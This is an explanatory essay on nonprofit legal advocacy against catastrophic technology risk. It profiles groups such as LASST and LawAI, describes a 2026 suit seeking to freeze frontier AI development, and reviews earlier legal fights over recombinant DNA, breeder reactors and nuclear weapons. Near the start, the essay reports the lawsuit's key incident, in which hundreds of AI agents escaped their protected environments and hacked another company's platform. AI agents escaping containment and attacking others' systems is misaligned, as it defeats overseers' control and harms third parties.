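# Nonprofit legal advocacy on catastrophic technology risk, and what lawyers can contribute to governing science

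## Who uses the law against catastrophic technology risk, and with what tools?

A handful of charities use courts, legal research and public law enforcers to try to reduce catastrophic risks from technology. Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse, and they include existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent ruin. Nearly all of the charities' work concerns advanced artificial intelligence or research on dangerous pathogens. The field is young and mostly American.

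A lawsuit from late 2026 illustrates what such groups do. On 12 November, Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) appeared as one of the lawyers for four other nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, in a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident that July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments and hacked another company's platform. It then cites the companies' own warnings as evidence, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs want a judge to stop all five companies from developing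 or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are suing under a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices, which they say the companies broke by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

This is far more ambitious than most of LASST's earlier work, which consisted of briefs in other people's cases and appeals to state officials.

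### The organisations

Whitmer founded LASST in 2024 after more than 15 years as a commercial litigator. The group works mainly through courts, on both AI and biotechnology. LASST's job notice *Lawyer* (2026) describes a small, fully remote team with employees and contractors in several states, and offers $150,000 to $180,000 a year to a lawyer with at least three years of court-focused experience. Its senior counsel used to be a staff attorney in the technology enforcement division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science*, a digest of the group's 2024 tax filing, lists revenue of $756,000 and total assets of $668,000, so LASST seems to have spent little of its money in its first year. One officer received about $30,000 and two were unpaid. The same revenue would pay four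 or five lawyers at the advertised salary if LASST had no other expenses.

One of its funders is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives partly through a grant process in which outside evaluators score applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $150,000 for LASST, including $50,000 pledged to match other donations. It also lists $516,000 for Encode, a campaigning group, and $101,000 for another legal organisation, Stichting Legal Safety Lab. The three grants make up about 2 per cent of the $34.33 million round, so legal work gets a small share of the money even from donors who worry about catastrophe. Encode's grant was for general support, not specifically for court work.

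The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that researches and advises. According to its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI began at Harvard Law School in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met and launched the Legal Priorities Project to find out which areas of legal research would do the most good. The legal scholar John Bliss calls this approach, ranking causes and then reasoning backwards from the goal, the priorities methodology. The project looked at subjects from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions, decided that AI mattered most, and dropped the rest. LawAI now has one team on US law and policy, another on the European Union's AI Act, and a third on longer-range ideas such as "law-following AI", systems designed to obey the law. LawAI's main offices are in Washington and in Cambridge, England.

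LawAI is also much richer than LASST. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which collects LawAI's tax filings under its older name, shows revenue of $156,000 in 2020, $963,000 in 2023 and $7.85 million in 2024, about ten times LASST's figure for the same year. Contributions made up 98 per cent of the 2024 total. The jump suggests one or a few very large gifts, though the summary does not identify donors. LawAI spent $2.06 million that year and ended it with net assets of about $6 million, enough to cover nearly three years of spending at that rate.

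The Center for Law & AI Risk tries to make AI risk a field of study among legal scholars. Encode campaigns for legislation and files briefs in court. LASST helped write Encode's brief in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

Tech Justice Law differs from all of these groups. Its *Our Issue Areas* lists AI safety alongside scams, digital likeness, human rights and freedom of thought, and the group represents people whom AI products have already harmed. It acted for the mother who brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after the death of her teenage son, who had been using the company's chatbot. Much of the legal difficulty in the work of LASST and its allies arises because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victim, injury or date. The two kinds of case still share some law. LASST follows *Garcia* because it raises the question of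 whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects what a chatbot produces. An AI company facing a claim about a much larger harm could raise the same defence.

### How an American case proceeds

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts, the law the defendant is accused of breaking and the remedy sought. The defendant usually responds first by asking the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiff would have no right to a remedy even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge agrees, the case can end before any evidence is heard. Otherwise it moves to discovery, when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Advocacy groups value discovery because it is one of the few ways to make a private company disclose internal documents. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial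 when nobody can seriously dispute the facts that matter. Any remaining claims go to trial. The loser can appeal to a higher court, which hears no new witnesses and mainly reviews whether the judge got the law right.

Litigation is slow. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023 over the use of copyrighted books to train its models, and the *New York Times* sued in December. A dozen similar cases came together before one Manhattan judge in April 2025, but the parties didn't ask that judge to decide the central question without a trial until September 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Three years is normal for complex litigation, but it may be too long for the plaintiffs in the November suit, who argue that AI companies are fast approaching the point where their systems improve themselves.

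Other cases are dismissed early. In *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*, people who had caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it sued a research nonprofit in New York, alleging that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The trial judge dismissed every claim, and the plaintiffs appealed. LASST then filed a brief because of the precedent the case could set.

A precedent is a ruling that later courts must or may follow. Trial courts must follow the rulings of the appeal court above them, but a trial judge's opinion can only persuade other judges, not bind them. The trial judge in *McKinniss* had written that laboratory accidents are rare and that reasonable care can remove the risks of scientific research. LASST feared that later courts would take this to mean that strict liability could never apply to research, however dangerous. Trial judges would have had to follow the passage if the appeal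 court had adopted it, so LASST cared about how the appeal court worded its opinion, whichever side won.

Strict liability is part of tort law, which lets people sue over harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that burden for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous even when done carefully. LASST wants courts to treat some pathogen research the same way when a laboratory does it at too low a biosafety level. Its argument starts with a gap in regulation. The federal policy of May 2024 on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (those that researchers have altered so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity) applied only to government-funded research. The main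 federal programme that covers private laboratories applies to a list of known agents, which officials update every two years. The prospect of a tort suit may be the only legal pressure on a private laboratory making something that is not on the list.

The two main remedies courts can order are damages, which are money for harm done, and injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. Damages suit a bereaved parent's claim better than a catastrophe, because they are paid after the event and someone has to be able to afford them. To make this point, the November plaintiffs cite Anthropic's own filing for its stock-market listing. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, the company told investors there that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs ask for an injunction and no damages, and the California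 statute would not give damages to a private plaintiff anyway. Damages can still prevent harm if the fear of paying them changes behaviour beforehand, and LASST hopes strict liability would have this effect in pathogen research.

The United States has federal courts and a separate court system in each state. Federal courts hear cases under federal law and the Constitution, and also suits between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. State courts hear nearly everything else, including most tort claims and most disputes about charities and companies, and each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. Copyright law is federal, so the authors' cases went to a federal judge. The November suit rests on a California statute, and the plaintiffs filed it in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. *McKinniss* also began in a state trial court,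 which in New York is called the Supreme Court. The choice of court matters because federal courts are often stricter about standing, the requirement that whoever sues has an injury of their own that the court can remedy. Most of the visible activity is still in federal courts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), which built a public tracker of technology cases with Tech Justice Law and others, counts hundreds of lawsuits against technology companies and follows mainly those in federal courts.

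### The tools

Lawsuits are only part of the kit. Between them, these organisations use seven tools:

- Legal research establishes what existing law already requires or permits, and where new rules would have to fill a gap.
- An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, puts written argument before a judge from someone who is not a party to the case; the judge in the OpenAI copyright litigation approved 56 of them on a single day.
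- Impact litigation is a lawsuit whose main purpose is to change the law or a practice, beyond the outcome for the person suing, and Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a clear case of it.
- A petition to an attorney general asks a state's chief law officer, who can sue for the public and supervises charities, to use powers that private groups lack, as former OpenAI employees and several charities did in California and Delaware when, Fortune (2025) reported, they tried to block the company's restructuring.
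- A public records request makes a government body search its files and hand over what the law does not let it withhold.
- Advice to lawmakers ranges from comments on a draft regulation to the wording of a bill.
- Representation of whistleblowers gives people inside a company a lawyer before, during or after they disclose a danger.

LASST runs a fund for this last purpose, which covers only AI and legal problems in the United States. Its lawyers give free, confidential advice, and it makes grants for lawyers' fees, court costs, answering subpoenas and fighting employer retaliation. AIWI's *LASST*, a guide for people thinking of speaking out, lists current and former staff and contractors among those who can apply, along with supporters such as journalists and relatives. Whistleblowers themselves do not have to prove financial need. The fund does not pay living expenses, which may be the largest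 cost for someone who loses a job over a disclosure.

Public records requests are the least conspicuous of the seven tools and among the cheapest. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency nominally has 20 working days to respond, though complicated requests often take far longer, and it may withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberation. A requester who is refused can sue. States have similar laws, which generally cover public universities, where a good deal of pathogen research is done. LASST files requests under both federal and state law to gather facts for later legal action, and its job notice lists drafting FOIA requests among a new lawyer's duties.

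The main limitation of these laws is that they bind government, not private firms. A request can reveal what an AI company sent to an agency, if no exemption applies, but not the company's internal test results. Researchers can sometimes learn more from documents that companies must file with the state. LASST read the corporate filings of xAI, Musk's AI company, and found that it was no longer a public benefit corporation, despite what it had told the public and at least one court. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. LASST concluded that the corporate form is not a robust way to make AI companies safe. One company's conduct is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but the discovery shows that an AI developer could give up the status without the public noticing.

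## How did lawyers shape earlier disputes over dangerous science?

Half a century before LASST opened, lawyers were warning scientists about hazardous research and suing the agencies that funded it. One of the best-known episodes did not involve a lawsuit.

### Asilomar

By the early 1970s molecular biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to suspend two types of experiment. The following February about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume them.

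A few lawyers also attended the meeting. Dworkin (1978) counted four, including himself, in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. Another of them, the law professor Harold Green, remembered five in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*. Green also recalled that a young biologist, shocked to learn he was a lawyer, asked, "What are you doing here?" The organisers may have partly shared this reaction, since they gave the lawyers a short slot on the first afternoon and one evening in a meeting that ran from Monday morning to Thursday noon.

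Green told Monday's audience that government would end up deciding the policy. On Wednesday night Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer married to one of the organisers, said that the public was paying for the research and would want a say in its risks. Alexander Capron, a law professor, complained that the scientists were discussing technique when they had come to settle policy, and told them to expect regulation. Dworkin then explained what could happen legally if somebody got hurt, covering negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation. He also mentioned that the secretary of labor might have final authority over laboratory safety. He later wrote that a legal audience would have found all this elementary, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control.

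The organisers sat up that night drafting a statement, and several of them told Dworkin the next day that the legal discussion had greatly influenced it. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history that draws on the conference tapes, similarly says that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The statement ended the pause for most experiments, subject to safeguards, and the meeting adopted it the morning after the drafting, with four or five votes against. A day later, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, made it the interim rule for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976 and did not relax their substantive requirements until the end of 1978.

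It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lawyers. The most direct evidence is Dworkin's report of what the drafters told him, and neither he nor Fredrickson identifies a safeguard that the lawyers added. Three panels of scientists had proposed containment rules before Wednesday evening. The lawyers probably did more to make the consequences of failure look serious than to shape the rules.

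Dworkin was not much impressed by the result. Scientists had outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one, the statement was not binding, and nobody raised the question of whether the research should be done at all. Self-restraint did not keep outsiders away either. Towns, states and Congress spent years fighting over recombinant DNA, much as the lawyers had predicted. The essay *CRISPR Democracy* in Issues in Science and Technology warns later reformers against relying on a mythic "Asilomar-in-memory", and Dworkin's eyewitness account supports the warning.

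### Environmental review as a lever

The Asilomar lawyers could only advise. Opponents of other technologies had a statute they could enforce, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970. It works in steps:

1. A federal agency proposes a "major Federal action". This can include funding, licensing or permitting somebody else's project.
2. Unless the agency has exempted that type of action in advance, it writes a short environmental assessment to find out whether the effects could be significant.
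3. If they could, it must write a full environmental impact statement, which covers the expected harm, any harm it cannot avoid, and the alternatives. If not, it publishes a finding of no significant impact and explains why.
4. Opponents with standing can sue, arguing that the agency skipped a step or ignored a serious effect.
5. A judge who agrees can send the decision back, and may block the project until the agency has done the work.

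The agency can then go ahead however bad the findings are. Opponents win disclosure and delay, and delay can harm a project that depends on investors, an annual budget or a planting season.

At first it was unclear whether the law covered a technology still under development. The test case concerned the breeder reactor, which turns common uranium into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it burns. President Nixon had promised a working demonstration plant by 1980. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, said it had to study each plant but not the whole programme. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific issues to the public, sued with a lawyer from the Natural Resources Defense Council. It lost in the trial court, where the judge held that the duty arose only when the Commission built a demonstration plant, according to Environmental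 Law Reporter's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1972).

The federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision the next year. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, saw a problem of timing. Early in research an agency knows too little to write anything useful, and he did not want impact statements modelled on Jules Verne. But once a technology is ready for the market, the money already spent on it creates pressure to use it, and a study comes too late to matter. He proposed four questions for finding the right moment:

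- How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
- How much does the agency already know about its effects and the alternatives?
- How far is current spending closing off other options?
- How severe would the effects be?

All four favoured doing a study at that point. The government was spending more than $100 million a year on the breeder, and the Commission expected 600,000 cubic feet of high-level radioactive waste by 2000. The Commission had said that forecasting the programme's effects would mean looking into a crystal ball, yet it had already given Congress a cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000 and left out the environmental costs. Wright thought that if the Commission could forecast the benefits, it could also forecast the waste.

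The judge also interpreted standing broadly. The Institute's work was informing the public, and he held that having less to tell them without a study was enough of an injury to let it sue. Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody could challenge a long-range programme until it had hurt someone. The opinion closes with a passage from a 1968 article by Harold Green, who complained that "small closed circles of experts" were deciding which risks the public should bear. Green raised the same concern at Asilomar two years after the ruling. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) called the ruling a landmark because earlier cases had mostly concerned individual projects.

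The plaintiffs had not asked for an injunction, so work on the reactor continued. The Commission's successor published the study in December 1975, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* later updated it. By then the programme was in trouble for other reasons. *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said that the date for commercial use had slipped from 1986 to about 2020. The reasons it listed included nuclear proliferation, weak demand, poor economics, doubts about safety, and a demonstration plant that critics thought too small, too costly and obsolete. It did not list environmental review. Congress ended the demonstration project in 1983. The lawsuit gave critics a public document to cite, but there is little sign that it caused the breeder programme's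 end.

### Bacteria on a potato field

The next case did stop an experiment. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at Berkeley, wanted to spray crops with bacteria they had engineered not to trigger frost. NIH's 1976 guidelines had banned the release of engineered organisms outdoors, but a 1978 revision let the director grant exceptions. The agency's advisory committee first backed the test by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the test in June 1983.

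Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against genetic engineering, sued that September with his Foundation on Economic Trends and others. On 18 May 1984, a week before the planned start, the trial judge, John Sirica, blocked the test and barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release.

The appeal court kept the first order and lifted the second. Wright, who wrote this opinion too, focused on the chance that the bacteria would spread beyond the test site, a hazard NIH had named in its own 1976 impact statement. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, Wright (1985) found only one sentence about that hazard in the record for this test. According to that sentence, few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. The committee's reviewer had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' application. Wright found that NIH had never seriously considered what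 the bacteria might do if they spread, though he did not find that they were dangerous. He said NIH could judge other releases one at a time if it did so properly, but should at least consider a study of the whole field.

The University of California argued that NEPA binds federal agencies and could not stop a university. The court disagreed because the university had accepted NIH approval as a condition of its research money. That reasoning did not apply to a company spending its own money. Sirica had already declined to stop NIH from reviewing experiments that companies submitted voluntarily.

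The company Advanced Genetic Sciences applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in July 1985 to test similar bacteria under pesticide law. EPA describes a fuller review than NIH had given the Berkeley test, with outside peer review and comments from several agencies and from Rifkin's lawyer. Rifkin's foundation sued again, but a judge upheld the permit in March 1986, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Local politicians had more effect than the lawsuit, because Monterey County had already imposed a moratorium that forced the company to find another site, as the law journal article *Deliberate Release* (1988) notes. The company sprayed a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987. Lindow's potato test began five days later, almost three years after its original date. Neither test caused any known environmental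 harm.

One of the judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the outcome but disliked how Rifkin's side had reached it. NIH had announced the experiment and invited comments, and the foundation had sent none. MacKinnon thought NIH would probably have answered the foundation's objections without a lawsuit, and he feared that litigants would cripple a promising science by delay. The experiment did no harm, but that does not prove him right, because NIH had not done the analysis that would have justified expecting that result. Still, a comment letter would have been cheaper than a lawsuit and might have produced the same analysis sooner.

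Maxine Singer, the Asilomar organiser whose husband had led the lawyers' panel, doubted that judges were competent to handle such cases. She quoted Sirica's description of recombinant DNA and asked whether his training qualified him to write it. Green replied that she had found nothing wrong with the description and that the ruling did not depend on it. He had a point, because Sirica and Wright had to decide whether NIH had considered an obvious hazard, which requires much less knowledge of biology than deciding how dangerous the hazard is.

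### How the Supreme Court narrowed the lever

The Supreme Court rejected Wright's four-question test in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). It held that an agency owes an impact statement only once it has made an actual proposal, and that judges may not weigh factors of their own to require one earlier. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about engineered alfalfa, the Court held that violating NEPA does not automatically justify an injunction. Wright had treated the missing analysis in the bacteria case as an irreparable injury in itself, but since *Monsanto*, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to suffer real harm.

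Lawsuits over environmental review remained useful, though less powerful. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the Department of Energy had not properly studied its two-state plan to make plutonium cores for nuclear weapons, but declined to halt construction, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Judge rules for antis in lawsuit over environmental study* (2024). The plaintiffs still called the ruling a victory because, as SRS Watch explained, the department would now have to study the whole programme. The breeder plaintiffs had won roughly the same thing in 1973.

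The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, and the federal railway regulator approved it after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the statement did not adequately examine the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

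His opinion makes such suits harder to win in three ways. Judges must defer substantially to the agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects that its decision might lead to, such as new oil wells. And even a gap in the study does not by itself justify cancelling an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently if the study had been complete. Congress had already set page limits and deadlines for impact statements in 2023.

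The breeder case would be much harder to win today. The harm Wright feared would have come mostly from commercial plants that power companies might build decades later, and an agency could now call those separate projects. The plaintiffs would reply that the programme existed to bring about those plants. The bacteria case looks stronger. Kavanaugh accepted that agencies may have to consider a project's own effects even when they appear some distance away, such as emissions that travel downwind, and bacteria drifting off a potato field are much like those emissions. NIH had also barely considered the hazard, so a court would have few judgments to defer to. Rifkin would still have to satisfy *Monsanto* to get an injunction.

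### Nuclear weapons at the World Court

No domestic statute could govern the nuclear arsenals of several countries, so another group of lawyers turned to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. Only states can bring cases there, but the United Nations General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and some UN agencies can ask about matters within their work. Advisory opinions are not binding, though governments and other courts may treat them as authoritative accounts of the law.

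Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate, began writing to governments in the late 1980s, urging them to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether nuclear weapons were legal. In 1992 associations of lawyers, doctors and peace campaigners took up the idea as the World Court Project and lobbied diplomats to put it to a vote. The World Health Organization's assembly sent the court a question in 1993. The UN General Assembly sent its own in December 1994, by 78 votes to 43 with 38 abstentions, over the objections of the United States, Britain, France and Russia. The campaign survived because of this second request, since the court refused, by 11 votes to 3, to answer the health agency, whose mandate covered the health effects of nuclear weapons and not their legality.

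The court gave its opinion on 8 July 1996. It held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt it. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought nuclear weapons unlawful without exception, so ten of the fourteen judges considered their use at least generally unlawful. The court also held, unanimously, that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion.

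No nuclear power disarmed as a result. In 1999 a Scottish sheriff, Margaret Gimblett, acquitted three women who had damaged equipment connected with Britain's Trident submarines, after they argued that the weapons were illegal. Scotland's High Court rejected that reasoning two years later.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, then tried to enforce the duty to negotiate. In April 2014 it filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to take part. In October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country had not made its complaint clear enough beforehand for the other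 side to know about it. The judges voted nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and split eight to eight in the British one, which the president's casting vote decided. A separate suit in the United States failed in 2017, when a federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce the treaty promise to negotiate.

### What the disputes share, and where they differ

None of these lawyers had to prove that a disaster was coming. Dworkin only had to raise the possibility of a lawsuit, the American plaintiffs had to show that a required study was missing, and the World Court campaigners had to win a majority in the General Assembly. This matters to groups like LASST, which usually have no victim to represent. But even a complete win did not forbid the dangerous technology. The breeder programme continued, researchers released the bacteria onto the field, and the nuclear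 powers kept their weapons.

These efforts differed most in whom the lawyers could reach. At Asilomar they had no power over anyone, but they were talking to the people who ran the experiments, and NIH was ready to turn the scientists' promises into funding conditions. The ICJ had far more authority, but it had to address governments that had opposed putting the question to it. NEPA gave the American plaintiffs a court order, but only where a federal agency was funding or approving the work. That limit defeated opponents of a European particle collider in 2008, when a judge in Hawaii ruled that America's minor contribution did not count as a major federal action. An AI company that trains a model with its own money usually needs no federal permission, which leaves a NEPA plaintiff no federal decision to challenge, though a data centre or power line may need a permit.

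## How do these organisations decide what to do, and for whom?

Most lawyers work on the problems their clients bring them. LASST and LawAI have no victims to represent yet, so they must choose which dangers to work on, how, and on whose behalf.

The most detailed account of how such lawyers choose is *Existential Advocacy* (2024), by John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver. It draws on three years of research centred on the Legal Priorities Project, which later became LawAI. For five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss observed the group's online meetings, 59 in all, and read its internal documents. He also interviewed 53 people from the Project and other organisations working on existential risk, and went to more than twenty conferences and workshops.

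After the five months, Bliss kept attending meetings and joined discussions of strategy, and he generally agrees with the members that existential risk matters. The Legal Priorities Project gave him a one-year residency as a senior research fellow and counted his article among its own papers for 2022. He is still a research affiliate, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). He discloses his participation and warns that his good relations with the group probably influenced some of his interpretations. His study is strong evidence of how these lawyers talk and deliberate, but much weaker evidence that their way of choosing works, because he did not compare their results with anyone else's.

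### Choosing a cause

Public interest lawyers usually start with a cause. They may belong to the community it concerns, share its politics, or have clients who ask for help. Few compare the cause systematically with other things they could do. Bliss cites a study by the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14 per cent of public interest law organisations had extensive formal procedures for making decisions.

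The Project tried to start with no cause at all. It borrowed this approach, the priorities methodology, from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the time and money available. The starting point is cause neutrality, a willingness to work on any problem in the world. Members discussed their basic moral commitments before anything else. Many leaned towards utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, but most were reluctant to accept it whole, and some described themselves as "2/3 utilitarian". They then compared problems on three criteria:

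- Importance is the number of people a problem affects and how badly it affects them.
- Neglect is the lack of attention from others, which matters because the first lawyer to work on a problem can usually achieve more than the hundredth.
- Tractability is the chance of making a real difference without doing comparable harm elsewhere.

When Bliss began observing, the Project concentrated on engineered pandemics. Such a pandemic could kill a great many people, governments paid little attention to it, and there was some evidence that lawsuits could curb unsafe laboratory practices. Members also rated AI as highly important and neglected, but saw less that lawyers could do about it. When openings for legal and political work on AI appeared, the Project shifted towards AI. It told supporters that the shift had begun in 2022 and that AI would become more central to its research in 2023.

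The move shows that the method can change what people do. The group left biosecurity even though one of the Project's staff had surveyed experts in the field in 2022 to find the most promising legal measures.

It is harder to show that the three criteria drove the decision. Two of them conflict here, since the openings appeared as governments began to take AI seriously, and government attention makes a problem less neglected. LawAI's partial answer is that rigorous legal research on AI was still scarce. The people making the choice were also already close to the AI field. Three of the five directors named in the Project's report on 2022 worked at OpenAI or at GovAI, a research centre on the governance of AI. They may have understood the danger better than most people, or it may just have been more salient to them. Bliss's evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

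### Working backwards from the goal

Once the Project had a cause, it drew up a theory of change, a map of the steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce its goal. Members started at the end and asked what would have to happen just before it, then what would have to happen before that. Bliss describes one chain from an internal document:

1. The end goal is a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe, which the document admitted was "far too vague to guide our decision-making".
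2. To get there, policymakers must know about research on existential risk and value it.
3. For that, the Project needs relationships with policymakers, and some of its affiliates need to go into policy careers.
4. For that, it needs relationships with organisations already working with policymakers.

The last step is a task someone can start next Monday. If new information changes a step higher up, the members are supposed to reconsider everything below it.

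For each proposal, they also asked what would happen if they did nothing. When the United Nations was preparing a Declaration on Future Generations, the Project debated at length whether its comments would change the text, and whether the same hours would do more good elsewhere. When they considered a lawsuit, one question was whether a legislature would deal with the issue anyway.

They also counted effects other than court orders. A lawsuit might educate the public, encourage supporters or attract money even if the plaintiffs lost. These effects are real but hard to measure, and advocates can claim them for almost any lawsuit, so they also make a weak project easier to defend.

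Scholars have long disputed whether courts can change society, and the lawyers Bliss studied were unusually sceptical. One recalled that effective altruists used to think "litigation is useless, law is useless", and that they advised law students to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. The Project still set up an impact litigation team, with a human rights lawyer from Costa Rica, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer. But by the time Bliss published, working backwards from the goal had led the team to shift from litigation towards advising on legislation and regulation.

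### An invented comparison

Bliss gives no example with figures, so the example below and its figures are invented. A legal charity can write an amicus brief for $20,000 or bring a test case for $1 million. It measures success in points, each representing the same small reduction in risk.

| | Amicus brief | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of making the difference | 5% | 10% |
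| Effect if it does | 10 points | 200 points |
| Expected effect (chance × effect) | 0.5 points | 20 points |
| Expected effect per $100,000 | 2.5 points | 2 points |

The test case has forty times the expected effect but costs fifty times as much, so the brief is better value. If the brief's chance of changing the judge's opinion is 3 per cent rather than 5, its score drops to 1.5 points per $100,000 and the test case becomes better value, but no lawyer can reliably tell those two chances apart.

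The size of the budget matters too. If only five cases a year deserve a brief, the charity can buy 2.5 points for $100,000 but has no similar work left to fund. A rich charity might therefore choose the test case even though it earns fewer points per dollar. A small charity could not afford it, since $1 million is more than LASST's entire revenue in 2024.

A lost case can also do harm. If the test case has a 30 per cent chance of setting a bad precedent, which would subtract 50 points, its expected effect falls from 20 points to 5. Including this risk changes the result more than the doubt about the brief did, and an optimistic lawyer could easily leave it out. The exercise is useful for finding out which guess a decision depends on, but the ranking it produces is not very reliable.

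### Starting from the courtroom

LASST started from a method, litigation. Whitmer wrote on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek funding, that the plan was to use a litigator's experience against global catastrophic risks. LASST follows what courts are doing on AI and biosafety, and looks for cases in which a brief might influence an important ruling. It is watching *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, because the court ruled on companies' liability for the actions of AI agents they deploy. Much of LASST's timetable therefore depends on the courts. It joined the COVID-19 litigation only after the dismissal in *McKinniss*.

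When LASST files a brief in an existing lawsuit, somebody else has already found a plaintiff, paid for the case and brought it before a judge. But LASST cannot choose the plaintiffs or the facts. Politics or hostility to vaccines seemed to motivate some of the COVID-19 complaints, and LASST took care to state publicly that it is pro-vaccine and politically independent. It also cannot file a brief about a danger that nobody has sued over. A team working backwards from the goal could notice such a gap, but it might then have no case in which to address it.

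LASST and the Project differ in emphasis. Like the Project, LASST chose its two subjects for the scale of the harm they could cause, and both acted when an opportunity arose.

### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

By January 2026 LASST wanted to do more than respond to other people's cases. It advertised for a lawyer who would develop strategies for impact litigation, advise like-minded groups, and use the outcomes of relevant cases to inform its plans. Whitmer gave a Harvard talk on using the courts to hold AI companies accountable, which the Berkman Klein Center advertised as *Impact Litigation for Safe AI*. The suit that Whitmer helped to bring in November 2026 is that kind of case. LASST now does the work in the right-hand column of the invented table as well as the work in the left.

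LawAI has concentrated on research and advice. Its priority for 2026 is "radical optionality", its term for ensuring that governments have the information, staff and legal powers to act quickly once they know more. The aim is to avoid both early rules that may stifle useful technology and late ones that may arrive after people have lost control of it. In 2025, for example, LawAI published a plan for bringing technical experts into government during a national security crisis involving AI. It spent $5.1 million that year, about two and a half times as much as in 2024, and grew from 20 staff to 28.

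Keeping options open makes sense for people who are unsure what AI will do and expect to have time to find out. But if the November plaintiffs are right that little time is left before the danger arrives, a year spent preparing could be wasted.

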